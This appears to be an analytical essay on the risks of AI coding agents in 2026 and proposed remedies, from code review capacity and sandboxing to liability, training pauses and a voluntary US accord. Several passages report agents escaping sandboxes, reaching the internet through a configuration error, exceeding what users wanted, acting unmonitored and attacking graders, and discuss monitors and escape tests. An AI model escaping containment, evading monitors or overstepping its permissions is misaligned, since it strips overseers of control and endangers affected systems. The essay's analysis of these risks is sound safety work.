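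For its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (December 2025), CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, compared 320 ordinary pull requests written with AI and 150 written by people. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. CodeRabbit's own AI reviewer counted the problems, and the company couldn't be certain that the human group had used no AI. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites SWE-chat's logs, in which code that developers left to an agent without supervision introduced new vulnerabilities at nine times the human rate.

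None of these studies randomly assigned similar tasks to current agents and to people, which would be the fairest comparison. People may give agents quick prototypes where security matters less. A company therefore can't use the ratios to predict how much riskier its own code will become, although they all suggest that the risk will increase. Even if agents introduced vulnerabilities at the same rate as people, a team that produced twice as much code would produce twice as many vulnerabilities.

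Agents can also find flaws that people have missed. In September, OpenAI used agents to test its own defences, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. If someone fixes the flaws that agents find, a company that uses them to check code as well as write it may end up with safer software than before.

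### Approvals become routine

The usual safeguard against these risks is a person who approves the agent's actions and reviews its code. But experienced Claude Code users often turn on full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that when users are asked, they approve 93% of requests.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but it makes people stop reading the requests. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reading each one for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, and few people would stay alert when only one request in a five-day week, on average, is dangerous.

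Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It is unclear whether a bored developer would do better, since nobody seems to have given people the same test.

Supervision is also hard work for people who take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Willison, who uses coding agents heavily, is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising them.

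### Code arrives faster than people can read it

Suppose a team writes 6,000 lines of code a week. One reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and has 20 hours a week, enough to read 8,000 lines. The code contains one serious flaw per 1,000 lines, and careful reading catches 60% of them. Then the team adopts agents and its output doubles, with the same number of flaws per line.

| Situation | Hours of reading per week | Serious flaws written | Flaws missed |
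|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 15 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Output doubles, and a second reviewer helps | 30 | 12 | 4.8 |
| One reviewer reads 600 lines an hour and catches 40% | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |
| One reviewer reads 8,000 lines carefully and approves the rest unread | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |

The team could refuse to merge anything that the reviewer hasn't read carefully. The backlog of unread code would then grow by 4,000 lines a week. After 12 weeks it would reach 48,000 lines, which would take the reviewer six weeks to read even if everyone else stopped working.

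Hiring a second reviewer fixes the delay, but the team still misses twice as many flaws as before because there is twice as much code. To get back to 2.4 missed flaws, reviewers would have to catch 80% of flaws, or the agents would have to write code with half as many flaws. If an automatic reviewer removed half the flaws before a person saw the code, two careful human reviewers would also miss 2.4. This assumes that the remaining flaws are no harder for people to spot, and that the automatic reviewer doesn't overlook the same flaws as the agent that wrote the code.

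The numbers are invented, but reviewers do face this pressure. Chen and Stratton's study linked agents to longer reviews. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a study in which agents increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%. If all the extra code went through pull requests, the average pull request became about five times as long. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time for each one would have to read about five times as fast.

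### Less understanding of the code

Reviewers also need to know the system well enough to notice what is missing. Developers used to learn much of this by writing the code themselves.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. That group didn't finish significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The quiz came right after a short exercise, so it doesn't measure how much people know after a year of working with agents. Some participants who asked the AI for explanations did well, which suggests that how people use it matters.

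Code written with AI isn't necessarily harder for the next person to work on, though. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg and colleagues, 2025), developers extended programs that other people had written with or without AI assistants. The time they took and the quality of the result were about the same in both cases. This is fairly good news for maintenance, but the programs were small and people had still guided the work. If agents write almost all of a company's code, there may be nobody who knows why a particular check exists, even if each file is easy to read.

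Companies can also have another model read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. But according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that this reasoning has become less reliable for monitoring its newest models.

### Limiting access and making actions reversible

If people can't check everything an agent does, companies can limit the damage it can cause. They can give the agent only the access it needs for its task, which security engineers call least privilege. They can also isolate it from live systems and use a harness that allows only reversible actions.

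The best argument for these measures is that they work whatever the cause of the harm. A backup the agent couldn't reach would have protected PocketOS whether the agent was following a planted instruction or making a mistake. Companies can also adopt these measures without waiting for a research breakthrough or a new law.

However, these limits make agents less useful. An agent that can't change the live database can't repair it overnight, and somebody has to decide what each agent may do. One of the filters in the study Zorz describes left more tasks unfinished. Some actions, such as sending a customer list to a stranger, can't be undone. Limits set by the user don't prevent deliberate misuse, because the attacker is the one setting them.

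Isolation also gets harder as agents become better at breaking out. When OpenAI tested its defences in September, its agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no easy way for the agents to do this while hiding their activity from its monitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has introduced a test called Siren, which uses 26 sandboxes and various temptations to measure whether agents can escape and whether they try.

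### Keeping people legally responsible

Narayanan and Kapoor think legal and social accountability is a much more resilient way to control the speed of AI's effects and improve safety than slowing down the technology. A bank that has to pay for the damage its agents cause has a reason to limit, test and supervise them, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does.

But holding someone responsible doesn't make them able to supervise. In the review example, the law could make the reviewer answer for all 12,000 lines, but the reviewer would still have time to read only 8,000 carefully, and might just end up taking the blame. Liability would work better if it fell on the company, which can hire more reviewers or merge less code. Even then, liability comes after the damage, and a payment can't make leaked medical records private again.

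### No fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), all Hugging Face researchers at the time, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. They object only to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, not to agents with partial autonomy.

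The case for banning unsupervised agents is strongest where one mistake could be catastrophic, because even a small chance that a person notices something odd may be worth a long delay. It is weaker for a coding agent that works overnight on a copy of a project, where the worst result is a wasted night. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since a user can change a permission setting in a second. If a person approves everything out of habit, the agent still officially counts as supervised but is not much safer.

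### AI that answers instead of acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to AI agents called "Scientist AI". One part of the system would form theories that explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty, and neither would have goals of its own. Scientists could use the system for research. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

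This would address the reason agents try to escape, whereas a sandbox only makes escape harder. A system without the goal of passing a test has no reason to attack the grader. But nobody has shown that such a system can be as capable as the best agents. A harness could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which command is most likely to fix a bug and running the answer. The guardrail seems more practical than replacing agents, because customers pay for completed work.

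### A slower pace

All of these remedies take time, because companies have to test defences, train reviewers and go through court cases before anyone knows which rules work. That is the best reason for slowing down, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed that AI companies host independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

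A slowdown delays benefits, such as better agents for defending software, as well as risks. Companies that agree to slow down together so that none loses its lead also need a way to check on one another. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen over time, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI proposes using perplexity to measure pace. Perplexity would be simple to compare across companies, but it covers only the first stage of training. A company could keep it constant and still make its agents much more capable through reinforcement learning.

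### Pauses, the accord and the position in December 2026

OpenAI has paused training twice since the Hugging Face attack. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

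OpenAI's next pause, which lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, came after a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

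The September pause lasted 11 days, which was long enough to find and repair real faults. That is a good argument for pausing after an incident. But 11 days is about 3% of a year, so the pause did little to slow frontier AI development. OpenAI also decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume.

The main American agreement leaves similar decisions with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

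The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials on 3 December. By the end of December, each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor. Each should also announce by then how it will introduce controls, including controls to stop models accessing systems "in unexpected ways". The companies committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

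Auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards. If the companies write those standards and choose and pay the auditors, an audit may have little effect on a company that wants to keep going.

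Illinois has an audit law, so companies there can't drop audits when they become inconvenient. Congress could still override a state law with a national one. According to Mowshowitz's late-November roundup, senators were calling for action on AI. In the same weeks, OpenAI released two models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.
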